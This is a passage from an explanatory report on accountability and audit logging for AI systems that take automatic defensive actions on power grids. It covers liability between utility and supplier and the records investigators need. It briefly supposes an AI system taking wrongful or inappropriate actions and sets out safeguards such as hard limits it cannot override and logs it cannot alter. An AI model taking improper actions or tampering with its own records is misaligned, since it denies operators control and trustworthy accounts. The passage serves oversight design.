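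A European Union recital also calls for built-in limits that the system can't override. A cap on load shedding meets that description only if it runs on separate equipment. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the company using the system to follow its instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who must phone a manager before cancelling a block would not have enough authority.

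### Who answers for a mistake

CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that humans remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. National law and the contracts determine who pays for a mistake, but the utility can decide in advance who must explain it.

Kang and colleagues assign fault by identifying which safeguard failed and which organisation could have prevented the failure. The organisation using the system is responsible for its operating domain and its logs, and the supplier is responsible for unsafe updates to the model or its response plans. More than one organisation can be at fault. In their false-isolation scenario, the organisation using the system is at fault for the missing entry about the data move, and the supplier is at fault for a detector that was too sensitive to changes in its data.

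The utility will usually have to answer to customers and regulators for a wrongful action by the system, because it gave the system permission to act. The utility may have a claim against the supplier if an update caused the mistake, so the contract should require the supplier to announce updates before they take effect. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that the utility decide when to disable AI features.

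If an attack was missed because the detector's score stayed below the threshold, the person who approved the threshold should explain why it was reasonable. If the system warned the operator but left too little time to respond, for example two minutes for a task that takes ten, whoever chose approval mode despite the drill results is responsible, and it would be unfair to blame the operator.

A decision against automatic mode should also require a signature. Otherwise, managers risk blame for every wrongful automatic action but not for an attack that an automatic block could have stopped, so they will tend to leave too many countermeasures in advice mode.

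### What the logs must show

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what information the system had at the time and what it did. The table lists the main items that Kang and colleagues want recorded, with invented details for the contractor's workstation.

| Record | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Six settings changes from workstation 14, no work order | Run the decision again |
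| Versions | Model 4.2, permission 7 | Check whether an update changed the result |
| Score and possible actions | 0.93; end the session or cut off the substation | See which alternatives the system considered |
| Command and result | Block sent at 3:10:42, in force at 3:10:43 | Tell a bad decision from a failed device |
| Human response | Operator opened the alert at 3:14 and didn't override it | Find out whether a person could have intervened |
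| Rollback | Access restored at 3:33 | Measure how long the harm lasted |

CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the AI system needs its own identity in the logs, distinct from any ordinary user or machine. If it shared an engineer's account, investigators couldn't tell its commands from the engineer's, or from those of an intruder with the engineer's password. Device clocks also have to agree closely. The 2025 Wyoming collapse took 0.62 seconds, so a clock one second off would have put its events in the wrong order.

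The system must not be able to alter its own log. For drastic countermeasures, Kang and colleagues recommend sending the log to separate storage over a one-way connection. In their audit, a log passes if at least 95% of the required records are available. A utility should be stricter about a few of these records, because a log could reach 95% and still lack the command that opened a breaker.

A good way to use these records is to answer the four questions in NERC's analysis after a scheme operates: whether the grid's condition justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether the action helped, and whether it caused anything unintended. Investigators who checked only whether the Heywood scheme responded as designed in 2018 would have found nothing wrong with it.

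To investigate a missed attack, the utility also needs the scores that didn't trigger an alarm. If each score is stored with the version number and a summary of the inputs in a one-kilobyte record, a year of scores at 32-second intervals takes up about one gigabyte, so the utility can keep them for years. Full network traffic takes far more space, and many companies delete it after a few weeks. At the large Polish plant, an intruder was active nine months before the attack, so a log that went back only 90 days would have missed the beginning of the intrusion.
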